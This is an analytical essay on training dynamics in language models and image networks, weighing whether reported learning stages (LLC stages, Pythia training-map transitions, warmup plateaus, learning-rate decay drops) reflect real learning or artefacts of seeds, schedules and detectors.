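Repeating runs is a good way to rule out random measurement error. When Hoogland and colleagues reran only the sampler on the regression model, the LLC estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. In the original run, the estimate rose by only 3.56 during LR5, the last stage, so the rise might have been noise. If the direction of the change were random, the estimate would rise in all five runs only about 3 per cent of the time.

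The evidence for LM3, the stage in which the language model's LLC falls, is less consistent. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reports training the same model with three more seeds and finding no LM3 in some runs. The LLC fell by only 1.57 in the original run, and the later paper used fewer sampling chains, so the stage may have gone undetected. Alternatively, LM3 may occur in only some runs. If it occurred in seven runs in ten, all of the first five would have it 17 per cent of the time, so the two results don't contradict each other.

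Wang and colleagues also estimated the LLC of one attention head at a time, by letting the sampler change only that head's parameters. In every run, the LLC of the multigram heads, which help predict common combinations of tokens, began to fall after LM2. In runs without LM3, a rise elsewhere in the network may have offset this fall. If so, the same change occurred in every run, but a detector that uses the LLC of the whole network would find a boundary in only some of them.

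The components varied more. Counting the original, two runs had two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two had one of each. The induction heads, all in the second layer, were heads 6 and 7 in the original run, and head 0, head 6, and heads 1 and 3 in the others. A head's index is arbitrary, because swapping the parameters of two heads in a layer leaves the output unchanged, but the number of heads of each type is a property of the solution. The LLC curves had similar enough shapes across runs that groups fitted to the original run's curves mostly sorted the other runs' heads by function.

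Larger models show a similar pattern. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token appear at consistent times across the Pythia seeds, but in varying places. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, and induction heads emerged at nearly the same step within each combination.

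Runs can also reach a similar result through different steps. In all four runs described in *Embryology of a Language Model*, the map of tokens has the same overall shape, including a fin of spacing tokens. As the fin develops, tokens leave the main body of the map in only two of the runs, and the cause of this difference is unknown.

### What a few runs can prove

If a share q of all possible runs lacks a stage, the chance that n independent runs all have it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest q that still gives a chance of at least 5 per cent is

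q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

| Runs, all with the stage | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A stage that appears in five out of five runs could still be missing from nearly half of all runs. Mixed results leave even more uncertainty. If LM5 divides further in three runs out of five, the true share of runs in which it does so could be anywhere from 19 to 92 per cent (a 90 per cent confidence interval).

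These limits are based only on the count. Someone who already knows from interventions that a mechanism forms reliably can reasonably be more confident. The limits are also valid only if the detector makes no errors and the researcher reports every run.

Estimating the average date of a boundary takes fewer runs than estimating how often it appears, because each run gives a date rather than a yes or no. If the dates follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for their average extends 2.5 standard deviations to either side with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. The date when induction heads form hardly varies between runs, so three runs are enough for a useful estimate.

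### Ten seeds at five sizes

The largest set of repeat runs with detected stages comes from van der Wal and colleagues. At each of five Pythia sizes, they added nine runs with new seeds to the original run, for a total of 50 runs. For each size, they fitted a hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights and called the resulting sequence of states a training map.

They used five states at every model size to allow comparison between sizes, and this number was close to the best by the Bayesian information criterion. A run that passes through five states in order has four transitions, so the number of boundaries depends on this choice, but their timing could vary. The table gives the average step of each transition and its spread across seeds, in thousands of steps. The figures for the largest model exclude two failed runs.

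| Parameters | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31 million | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70 million | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160 million | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410 million | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The paper's text places the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts the table. This matters because other researchers date induction heads and several other circuits in Pythia to roughly steps 1,000 to 5,000. According to the table, only the first transition happens early enough to be related to those circuits.

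At the four smaller model sizes, the transitions occur at similar steps across seeds. All ten runs of the 160-million-parameter model make the first transition between the same two checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so its measured timing has no spread. Timing varies more between sizes, with the second transition ranging from step 18,000 to step 42,000.

The 410-million-parameter model is much less consistent, even without the failed runs. Its first transition comes at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. Since no transition can happen before step 0, a few late runs must be pulling the average up. For example, six runs at step 6,000 and two at step 54,000 would give nearly the same figures, even though no run would have its transition near the average. Van der Wal and colleagues leave the cause of the inconsistency for future work.

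The two failed runs used seeds 3 and 4. Both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, and they were the only runs of the 50 whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. The other eight runs of this size went through the states in order. The failed runs began to depart from that order long before their accuracy dropped. They entered the third state too early, went straight from it to the fifth, and then returned to earlier states.

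The training map gives little early warning, because van der Wal and colleagues could predict final accuracy reliably only when they used at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. At the other four sizes, where no run failed, they found that the maps did not predict final accuracy. Their regressions on the number of checkpoints in each state explained between 3 and 75 per cent of the variance, but with four free predictors and ten runs, unrelated numbers would explain 44 per cent on average.

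Two of the ten seeds failed, so the failure rate at this size could be as high as 51 per cent. The choice of seeds also matters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), for example, uses only the odd-numbered seeds, which include one of the two failures.

### Artefacts that repeat in every run

Runs that differ only in random seed and data order share a learning-rate schedule, training text and a detector. If one of these produces a boundary, that boundary will appear in every run, more reliably than many real changes would.

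Suppose a statistic of the weights rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 143,000 steps, and a detector fits five constant levels to it. The best fit has levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with boundaries at steps 28,600, 57,200, 85,800 and 114,400. Every seed gives the same four boundaries, although nothing happens at any of them. If one run drifts 3 per cent faster than another, its second boundary comes about 1,700 steps earlier, so the boundaries even vary slightly between runs, as real ones might.

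We can check whether the Pythia results rule this out by working out how long the runs stay in each state. The table gives these durations in thousands of steps, calculated from the average transition times.

| Parameters | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 14 million | 5 | 33 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| 31 million | 7 | 35 | 27 | 35 | 39 |
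| 70 million | 6 | 22 | 30 | 36 | 49 |
| 160 million | 2 | 16 | 43 | 39 | 43 |
| 410 million | 18 | 17 | 38 | 41 | 29 |

A curve that rises quickly at first and then steadily would fit the smallest model very well, but a straight line over the whole run doesn't fit, because the first state is far too short. Dividing the smallest model's run from step 5,000 to the end into four equal parts gives boundaries at steps 39,500, 74,000 and 108,500, close to the observed 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000. The last three states of the 160-million-parameter model are also nearly equal in length. In the 70-million-parameter model, each state is longer than the one before, as would happen if the drift gradually slowed.

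The sizes of the changes support the same conclusion. A straight line rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 has a range of about 3.5, so its five levels are 0.69 apart. For one transition found only in the stable runs of the largest model, the three most important changes Van der Wal and colleagues list are between 0.42 and 0.50, presumably in standard deviations. Steady drift could easily produce changes of that size. The transitions found only in the failed runs involve larger changes, of 1.4 to 3.0.

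This comparison is rough because the failed runs inflate the standard deviation. It also assumes that the researchers rescaled each statistic over the whole of training. Their description could mean that they rescaled it separately at each checkpoint, but that would have removed every trend the runs share, including the common transitions.

The later transitions in the Pythia runs may only divide up a smooth drift. The hidden Markov model also responds to abrupt changes, since it picked out the two failed runs. The early first transition requires some rapid change near the start, but either the schedule or learning could have caused it. Comparing the five-state model with a smooth curve on held-out seeds could determine whether the later transitions are more than a smooth drift.

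The detector could have the same effect in the experiment on data ordering. The same sequence of states recurred under all four orderings, perhaps because models learn the same things in the same order however the data is arranged. It might also have recurred because the states mainly reflect how far the weights have moved, which would produce the same sequence for any data.

Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the early transitions may be too consistent across runs to reveal how they relate to circuits. One could test whether a boundary follows the formation of induction heads by checking whether the boundary comes later in runs where the heads form later. But the first transition of the 160-million-parameter model has the same date in all ten runs, so the correlation can't be calculated. More closely spaced checkpoints might reveal some variation, but otherwise, as they say, the question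 may need interventions.

We would expect consistent timing across runs both from a schedule artefact and from a real change that depends mostly on the architecture and the data, so it isn't evidence of an artefact. Induction heads, for example, are a real mechanism, and they emerge at nearly the same step in every run with the same settings.

Hoogland and colleagues found the same five stages in all five runs of their regression model. But the runs presumably shared the same rising and falling learning rate, so we can't tell from them whether that schedule contributed to the later boundaries.

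### Changing more than the seed

Researchers can remove some of the shared causes by also varying the rest of the training recipe. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints from three families of language models. The Pythia models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with ten seeds at each of the five smaller sizes. The GPT-2 models came in two sizes, with four seeds each. Michaelov and colleagues trained the third family themselves, using six seeds for each of three architectures: a transformer and two models that read text through a running summary, the recurrent network RWKV and the state-space model Mamba. Each seed set the initial parameters and the data order, and for a given seed all three architectures saw the same text at the same step.

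At each checkpoint, they recorded the probability the model gave to each of about 78,000 words in context. They then fitted a regression that predicts the logarithm of this probability from the word's overall frequency, its probability given the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. In the first phase, the coefficient for frequency rises sharply. In the second, it falls while the coefficient for the previous four words rises. In the third, the coefficients begin to level off.

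All the models went through these phases in the same order, and different seeds gave almost identical curves. Among the models trained for the study, the predicted log-probabilities of any two had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards, even across architectures.

The timing varied between model families. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in the GPT-2 family the larger model entered them later. The GPT-2 models and the newly trained ones were trained on a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia, yet generally reached the phases in fewer steps, so counting tokens instead of steps would not make the timings agree.

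This is stronger evidence than another ten seeds of one model would be. The families differ in their training text and batch size, so a quirk of one training setup can't explain phases that appear in all of them. A steady drift is also less plausible here than for the training maps, because the coefficient for frequency rises and then falls. All the models are still trained to predict the next token in English text, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that this task may be the main cause of the phases. If so, the phases come from learning itself, as they must for a claim about stages to hold.

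The result applies to three broad phases of behaviour and doesn't show that the internal mechanisms are the same. Two of the three architectures lack the transformer-style attention heads in which an induction circuit could form. The researchers also analysed the non-transformer models only at small sizes and over about 2 billion tokens, less than the 2.5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads begin to form.

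### Averages and changes that only some runs undergo

Researchers often plot the average of several runs, which can hide a sharp change. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 in every run, but at different steps. The average at any step is the share of runs that have jumped. If the timing of the jumps is normally distributed with a standard deviation of s steps, the average takes 2.56s steps to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. For the second transition of the smallest Pythia model, s is 3,500, so the average would take about 9,000 steps to make this climb, although each run changes state between one checkpoint and the next.

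The detector should therefore process each run separately. Researchers can also shift the curves so that their jumps line up before averaging, but this can create a jump where there was none. If a researcher lines up curves of pure noise at their largest upward steps, the average will have a sharp upward step at that point. Lining up the runs by one measurement and averaging a different one is safer.

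Averages are even more misleading when some runs never make the change. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs able to add the longer numbers and others mostly unable to. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy grew gradually, but the most common accuracy jumped at the size where successful runs became the larger group.

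Scoring a whole answer as right or wrong can exaggerate such a split. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and still found the two groups.

They found the same pattern in a grammar task, where models turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fit both a rule based on sentence structure and one based on word order, and the test sentences show which rule a model has learned. In six-layer models, most of the 80 seeds followed the structural rule every time, while some never did. In three-layer models, the runs formed a single group at about 70 per cent.

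They also took a language model with 500 million parameters, reset part of its final layers in 80 random ways, and trained each version further on a mixture that included multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. The training losses did not split into groups in this way, so a detector that used only training loss could easily miss the difference. Because all the runs started from one trained network, they cover less variation than 80 models trained from scratch.

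Zhao and colleagues compared only finished models. But a network that follows the structural rule at the end must have learned it during training, and the others may never have learned it. A real stage boundary can therefore be missing from a run with the same settings. If only 30 per cent of runs undergo a change, a researcher who trains five seeds has a 17 per cent chance of missing it. If the change occurs in three runs out of ten and raises a score from 0 to 1, the average ends at 0.3, although every run ends at either 0 or 1.

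A boundary that appears in only some runs may still be real. Researchers can check whether a mechanism is present in exactly the runs that have the boundary, a test that isn't possible when every run has it. If the boundary and the mechanism each occur in three runs out of ten and are unrelated, the chance that they occur in the same three runs is 1 in 120.

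## Boundaries produced by learning-rate warmup

Repeat runs normally share a learning-rate schedule, which for a language model almost always starts with a warmup. Most early stages that researchers report occur during or just after this warmup.

### Why training begins with a warmup

A full-sized learning rate at the start of training can make the loss jump or even diverge if the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, is too high. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warmup is standard practice in large-scale training, and its main effect is to lower the sharpness gradually until training can tolerate a high rate. In that paper's experiments, warmups lasting 1 to 5 per cent of training left the loss curves noisy, while a warmup of 10 per cent made them noticeably smoother. In *Where Does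 Warm-Up Come From?*, Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026) assume that curvature falls as the loss gets closer to its minimum, and from this they derive a learning rate that first rises and then falls.

Warmup and early stages overlap partly because a network changes fastest at the start of training, which is also when a high learning rate is riskiest. Plotting training on a logarithmic axis makes the overlap look larger. Pythia's warmup is only 1 per cent of the 143,000 steps, but it fills 61 per cent of the width of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. The warmup also contains 12 of the 154 checkpoints.

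### How a high learning rate stalls the loss

Suppose a network has one parameter w and a loss of hw²/2, where h is the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a step with learning rate η takes w to

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w,

and multiplies the loss by (1 − ηh)². The loss shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which means that

η < 2/h.

At ηh = 1, a single step reaches the minimum. Above 1, each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side. A step leaves 81 per cent of the loss at ηh = 1.9 and 98 per cent at 1.99, so the loss almost stops falling as ηh nears the limit of 2. Above the limit the loss grows, by 21 per cent per step at ηh = 2.1.

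Optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient separately for each parameter. If the scaling factor is M, then Mh replaces h and the limit becomes 2/(Mh). With many parameters, the learning rate must stay below 2 divided by the largest preconditioned curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after this rescaling.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, prove a general version of the stalling. If g is the gradient and Λ is the largest preconditioned curvature along a step, then the step lowers the loss by at least

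η(1 − ηΛ/2) · gᵀMg.

This guaranteed drop goes to zero as η approaches 2/Λ. The actual drop can be larger if much of the gradient points in flatter directions, so we should expect a plateau only when a large share of the gradient lies in the sharp directions.

### The plateau after a 16-step warmup

Zhou and colleagues trained language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters, using batches of 7.8 million tokens. They cut the warmup to 16 steps, then held the learning rate constant at one of five peak values from about 0.0005 to 0.008. In every run, the loss fell quickly and then reached a plateau near the end of warmup. Higher peak rates produced higher spikes in the loss. The plateaus and spikes also appeared when they replaced AdamW with Muon, which is more stable, so they aren't just a start-up problem of AdamW.

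To explain the plateau, Zhou and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in one run of each size. The curvature is very low at initialization, jumps after the first update and then falls sharply. With a 16-step warmup, the learning rate reaches its peak while the curvature is still high. The same rate does no harm later in training because the network has moved to a flatter region. They found the same early fall in curvature with another architecture, two other optimizers and models of up to 530 million parameters.

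The explanation fits the pattern well, but the plotted eigenvalues are those of the plain Hessian, while the limit for AdamW depends on the preconditioned one. The theory also leaves out gradient noise and assumes a fixed preconditioner. So the measurements show that curvature fell at about the right time, but not that the runs were at the limit during the plateau.

The same account explains why a higher peak rate needs a longer warmup. In an invented run, the preconditioned curvature starts at 4,000 and halves every 100 steps, so a rate of 0.002 is safe only after step 200, when the curvature drops below 1,000. If the rate warms up to 0.002 in 16 steps, ηh is about 7.2 when warmup ends. With a longer linear warmup of T steps, ηh peaks at about 425/T, so it stays below 2 if the warmup lasts more than about 212 steps. Doubling the peak rate doubles the minimum warmup to about 425 steps. Zhou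 and colleagues found that the best warmup length grows in proportion to the peak rate over most of their range, though not at the highest rate.

### Artefact or triggered change?

A longer warmup makes the spikes less likely, so they depend on the schedule. The plateau is a schedule-triggered change if the network learns something different because of it, and a schedule artefact otherwise.

If the parameters only bounce back and forth in a few sharp directions, the loss stops falling for a while and then carries on as before, so the plateau would be an artefact. But *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes how the schedule could have a lasting effect. When the learning rate exceeds the stability limit, the instability pushes the network towards a flatter region and training becomes stable again, so the parameters end up somewhere they would not have gone at a lower rate.

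A flatter region of the loss can contain the same solution as a sharper one. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the correct product is 1, with a loss of (1 − ab)²/2. The weights 10 and 0.1 compute the same function as the weights 1 and 1, but the sharpness, which equals a² + b² when ab = 1, is 100.01 at the first setting and 2 at the second.

The fall in curvature might also happen without any instability. Zhou and colleagues measured the eigenvalues in runs with the shortened warmup, so their results don't show whether the instability caused the fall or it would have happened anyway. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* allows for both, since curvature falls by itself in some settings, with warmup only helping it along, and in others rises until the network reaches the limit. Riabinin and colleagues report that their assumption of falling curvature holds in real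 training runs, which suggests that the fall happens under many schedules.

The plateau is therefore probably an artefact, and the fall in curvature is probably a real change in the parameters, with its timing shifted by the schedule. We can't determine from the loss or the curvature whether the learned solution also changed. That would require comparing the model's predictions before and after the plateau.

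### Measures of change follow the learning rate

A warmup long enough to prevent spikes can still create boundaries, because the learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. Imagine a parameter sliding down an endless straight slope with a gradient of 1. Nothing qualitative ever happens to it. Between two checkpoints that are k steps apart, it moves by

η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₖ,

which is k times the average learning rate. If random noise moves the parameter instead, the typical distance is proportional to η√k. In both cases, doubling the learning rate doubles the change. A plot of the change between equally spaced checkpoints therefore climbs during warmup, peaks when warmup ends and sinks as the rate decays. A detector that looks for peaks would place a boundary at the end of warmup.

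Pythia's early checkpoints are unevenly spaced, which also affects how far the sliding parameter would move between them. The table gives this distance for neighbouring checkpoints, with the distance covered in 1,000 steps at the peak learning rate counted as 1.

| Checkpoints | At a constant rate | Under Pythia's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 256 to 512 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 512 to 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
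| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9,000 to 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 49,000 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 99,000 to 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 142,000 to 143,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The early rise appears even at a constant learning rate because the first checkpoints are so close together, but warmup makes it steeper. The late fall comes entirely from the learning-rate schedule.

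A curve published with the PolyPythias runs rises, levels off and falls at about the same steps as the sliding parameter. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal representations, on seven language tasks such as tagging parts of speech. They measured the angle between the probes from consecutive checkpoints as a sign of how much the representations had shifted. The angle grows until about step 1,000, stays level until about step 10,000, and then shrinks to around 20 degrees by the end of training.

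Van der Wal and colleagues note that the shift roughly follows the learning-rate schedule and peaks around the end of warmup. They still interpret its decline as a sign that the encoded information is stabilizing. They also report an average correlation of 0.94 between the curves for different model sizes, and conclude that small models are a good guide to the stability of larger ones. But all the sizes were trained with the same shape of schedule and measured at the same checkpoints, so their curves would look alike whatever the models had learned.

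Probe accuracy is better evidence. It begins to improve around step 1,000, rises quickly and levels off for most tasks around step 10,000. The learning rate can't explain the levelling off, since it is still at 99 per cent of its peak at that point. So the probes support a real period of learning between these steps, but the peak in the angle adds little evidence for it.

### Early training in Pythia, step by step

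Sources differ on when Pythia's warmup ends. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) puts it at the end of the first 1 per cent of training, which matches the 1,430 steps given in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The PolyPythias paper puts it "around step 2k", probably because step 2,000 is the first checkpoint saved after step 1,430. Peak learning rates range from 0.001 for the 70-million-parameter model down to 0.00012 for the largest (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023).

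The table places the reported events on this schedule. Its fourth column divides the cumulative learning rate (the sum of the rates of all steps so far) by the peak rate, which gives the equivalent number of steps at the peak rate. Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so this number is a fair guide to how far training could have gone.

| Step | Tokens | Learning rate, share of peak | Equivalent steps at full rate | Reported event |
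|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 million | 1% | 0.1 | Predictions start to leave the uniform distribution |
| 256 | 0.5 billion | 18% | 23 | Different seeds are most alike |
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 36% | 92 | Output matrix starts to reorganize |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 70% | 350 | Induction heads and other circuits start to form |
| 1,430 | 3.0 billion | 100% | 716 | Warmup ends |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 100% | 1,285 | Different seeds start to become more alike again |
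| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 100% | 4,280 | End of the range for circuit formation |

Only the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 lie close to the end of warmup, so a change at step 1,100, well before the learning rate peaks, looks the same in the released data as a change at step 1,900. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* describes this problem in a task where the model has to identify who receives an object. Accuracy temporarily drops below chance, and the released checkpoints were too far apart to resolve the drop. Retraining the model and saving it every 50 steps showed that accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

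In Pythia models of every size, circuits start to form at similar steps, when the learning rate is about 70 per cent of its peak. This consistency doesn't rule out an effect of warmup, because every size has the same warmup length. Hoogland et al. and Singh et al. both saw induction heads form at a constant learning rate, without warmup, so warmup isn't needed to produce them. It may still change the step at which they form.

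The output matrix converts a model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. He et al. found that this matrix reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600. They combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints and showed that the six rise together more than they would if each were shifted in time at random. That comparison can't rule out the learning-rate schedule as the cause, because a rising learning rate can increase all six measures at once. Word categories such as animals also become readable from the matrix during the same period, which is better evidence of a real change. The timing of the change still depends on the learning rate. When He et al. raised the rate for that matrix alone in small models, the matrix developed earlier.

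A detector can also find a boundary during warmup that has little to do with either learning or the schedule. In *The Ignition Index* (2026), a changepoint method places a boundary at step 256 of the 410-million-parameter model, where the average of a score based on fitted curves rises from 40 to 66. But from step 4,000 on, the score is mostly between 10 and 30, below its average before the boundary, so the method detected a temporary burst as a lasting rise. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the same score jumped to about 135 at step 8. That jump is almost certainly noise, because the learning rates up to that point added up to at most a fortieth of the full rate for a single step.

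### Four phases of agreement between seeds

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel) divides early training in Pythia into phases by comparing models that differ only in random seed. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions over pairs of models and 4,662 tokens of text. The models hardly change until about step 16, become much more alike until about step 256, grow apart until about step 2,000, and then slowly become more alike again. The checkpoints are about a factor of two apart, so each boundary could lie anywhere between half and twice the stated step.

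Fehlauer and colleagues warn that warmup may introduce artefacts, because behaviour changes fastest while the learning rate is rising. As evidence that warmup isn't the whole explanation, they note that the three smallest models have the same learning rate at every step but differ in how much runs with different seeds converge. Model size therefore matters too, but the boundaries might still move under a different warmup.

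During the first phase, the models give every token nearly the same probability because of how they are initialized. So the starting state is real, but the warmup schedule largely determines how long it lasts. Sixteen steps of warmup add up to about a tenth of one step at the full learning rate. Without warmup, the models might leave this state after a single update. Fehlauer and colleagues also suggest that so little changes because the learning rates are small.

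The second phase has much better support. By its end, the models' predictions closely match the overall frequencies of tokens, which researchers can calculate without looking at the models. Agreement between seeds also varies very little from one context to another, as we would expect if the models ignored context. Michaelov and colleagues found an early rise in the influence of word frequency in three model families with different training setups. The phase is therefore very likely real, although its timing depends on the learning-rate schedule.

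This phase suggests another explanation for the plateau that Zhou and colleagues saw. A model that has learned token frequencies, but not yet how to use context, can easily stop improving for a while. In the three smallest Pythia models, the cumulative learning rate at step 256 is 0.023. Zhou and colleagues' models reached the same sum between about step 9, at the highest peak rate, and step 55, at the lowest. Their 16-step warmup ended within this range. The comparison is rough because the models, data and batch sizes differ, but the explanation is easy to test. If it is right, the loss on the plateau should be close to the entropy of the token frequencies, which is the lowest loss possible without context.

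In the third phase, the predictions move away from token frequencies while the loss keeps falling. This is good evidence that the models have begun to use context, because no model can beat the frequency strategy without it. Predictions differ most between seeds on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns, and much less on frequent tokens.

The growing distance between seeds is weaker evidence, because warmup alone could produce it. In the one-parameter example of a schedule artefact, noise makes w fluctuate around its minimum with a variance of η/(2 − η). Two runs with different seeds then differ by an average squared distance of 2η/(2 − η), which is nearly proportional to η when η is small. Pythia's learning rate rises 5.6-fold between step 256 and the end of warmup. The squared distance between seeds that had learned the same solution would grow by about that factor, then shrink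 as the rate decayed. The output matrix is also reorganizing at this time, so part of the disagreement may come from how the models convert what they have learned into outputs.

The noise explanation fits the fourth phase less well. The learning rate barely changes between steps 2,000 and 10,000, so noise alone would not make the seeds more alike then. The explanation also predicts that models of every size should reconverge as the learning rate falls, but the smallest models end training about as far apart as they began.

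Around the start of the fourth phase, the models also begin to benefit more from long contexts. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token when it sees the preceding 400 tokens with its loss when it sees only 50. They suggest that induction heads may make training more stable as well as enabling in-context learning. The new ability is real, but only timing connects it to the reconvergence, and warmup ends in the same gap between checkpoints. The seeds also reconverge on BLiMP's sentence pairs, but those results come from the same Pythia runs, with the same learning-rate schedule. The BERT models show a similar divergence and reconvergence, but they have no checkpoints between step 0 and step 20,000, so they can't be used to date the earlier boundaries. A more direct test would be to train several seeds without the loss on tokens that copying can predict,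 as Şahin and colleagues did, and see whether they still reconverge.

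## Boundaries produced by learning-rate decay and batch-size changes

After warmup, the learning rate usually falls, and in some runs the batch size rises. Either change can make the loss drop steeply, even if the network has learned nothing new.

### The noise floor

In the one-parameter example of a schedule artefact, noise in the gradient kept a parameter hovering around its minimum. Adding curvature and batch size to that example shows how large the effect is. Let the loss be hw²/2, and let each training example give the gradient hw plus random noise of variance σ². Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the noise variance by B, so a step with learning rate η takes w to

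w′ = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ,

where ξ has mean zero and variance σ²/B. If w has variance V before the step, it has variance (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B afterwards. Once the hovering settles, the two are equal, which gives V = ησ²/(Bh(2 − ηh)). The average loss is hV/2, so

excess loss = ησ² / (2B(2 − ηh)).

This is the noise floor, the loss that remains because noise keeps the parameter moving. In the table, h and σ² are both 1, and a drop counts as complete when the average loss is within 10 per cent of its new floor.

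| Setting | Learning rate | Batch size | Noise floor | Steps to complete the drop | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 1 | 0.026 | – | – |
| Learning rate cut tenfold | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0025 | 227 | 227 |
| Batch size raised tenfold | 0.1 | 10 | 0.0026 | 22 | 220 |

The average value of w is 0 in every row, so both drops are artefacts of the schedule. The batch-size change gives the sharper drop when the curves are plotted against training steps, but the two curves look almost the same when plotted against the number of examples.

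When ηh is small, the floor is close to ησ²/(4B), so only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Raising the batch size 16-fold gave nearly the same loss curve as cutting the learning rate 16-fold at the same point. Combining a fourfold larger batch with a fourfold lower learning rate also gave that curve, but cutting the learning rate fourfold alone did not. Anyone comparing a boundary with the schedule therefore needs to check the batch size too, even if the learning rate is constant.

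### Stages under step-wise decay

Researchers who train image classifiers have long known this kind of boundary. They often use step decay, which holds the learning rate constant for a set number of epochs and then cuts it sharply. In *Learning Stages* (2019), You, Long and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs and varied only when the cut came. If the training loss had already levelled off, it dropped steeply within about an epoch of the cut, whenever the cut came. Without a cut, the loss stayed on its plateau.

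They then switched to full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole dataset and so has no sampling noise. The sharp transitions disappeared, and the best test accuracy was almost the same no matter when they cut the learning rate. This agrees with the formula, which gives a noise floor of zero at every learning rate when σ² is zero. But the full-batch runs were extremely unstable, and You and colleagues had to change other training settings to run them at all. Their conclusion depends on ignoring large oscillations and comparing the best values.

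They also suggested another explanation, that some patterns in the data give inconsistent gradients from batch to batch. At a high learning rate, this noise would keep the network from learning those patterns until the rate is cut. The boundary would then be a schedule-triggered change. Both this explanation and the noise-floor explanation depend on noise, so removing the noise can't show which is right.

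A transfer experiment provides some evidence for new learning. You et al. took a network from each of three stages of training on ImageNet, froze its features and used them to classify other sets of images. On ImageNet itself, accuracy rose by 15.3 points from the first stage to the second and by 6.6 from the second to the third, so the second gain was 0.43 times the first. On three other datasets this ratio was between 0.36 and 0.38, and on a set of sketches accuracy fell slightly in the last stage. The features gained after the last learning-rate cut therefore seem a little more specific to ImageNet. But the differences are small, and reducing noise in existing features might also help some datasets more than others.

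*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) gave an interpretation closer to the noise-floor explanation, in which training under step decay reaches a separate equilibrium at each learning rate except the last.

### The river valley

Many recent language models use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it quickly at the end. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and then sharply during the decay. To explain this, *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss landscape to a steep valley with a river along the bottom. The parameters drift downstream while noise throws them from one hillside to the other.

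The total loss then has two parts, the loss at the river and the extra loss from being up the hillside. For a straight river, Wen and colleagues prove that progress downstream follows the cumulative learning rate, while the hillside loss is about (d − 1)ησ²/2 for a network with d parameters. The one-parameter formula gives half as much for each steep direction, but both formulas make the hillside loss proportional to the learning rate.

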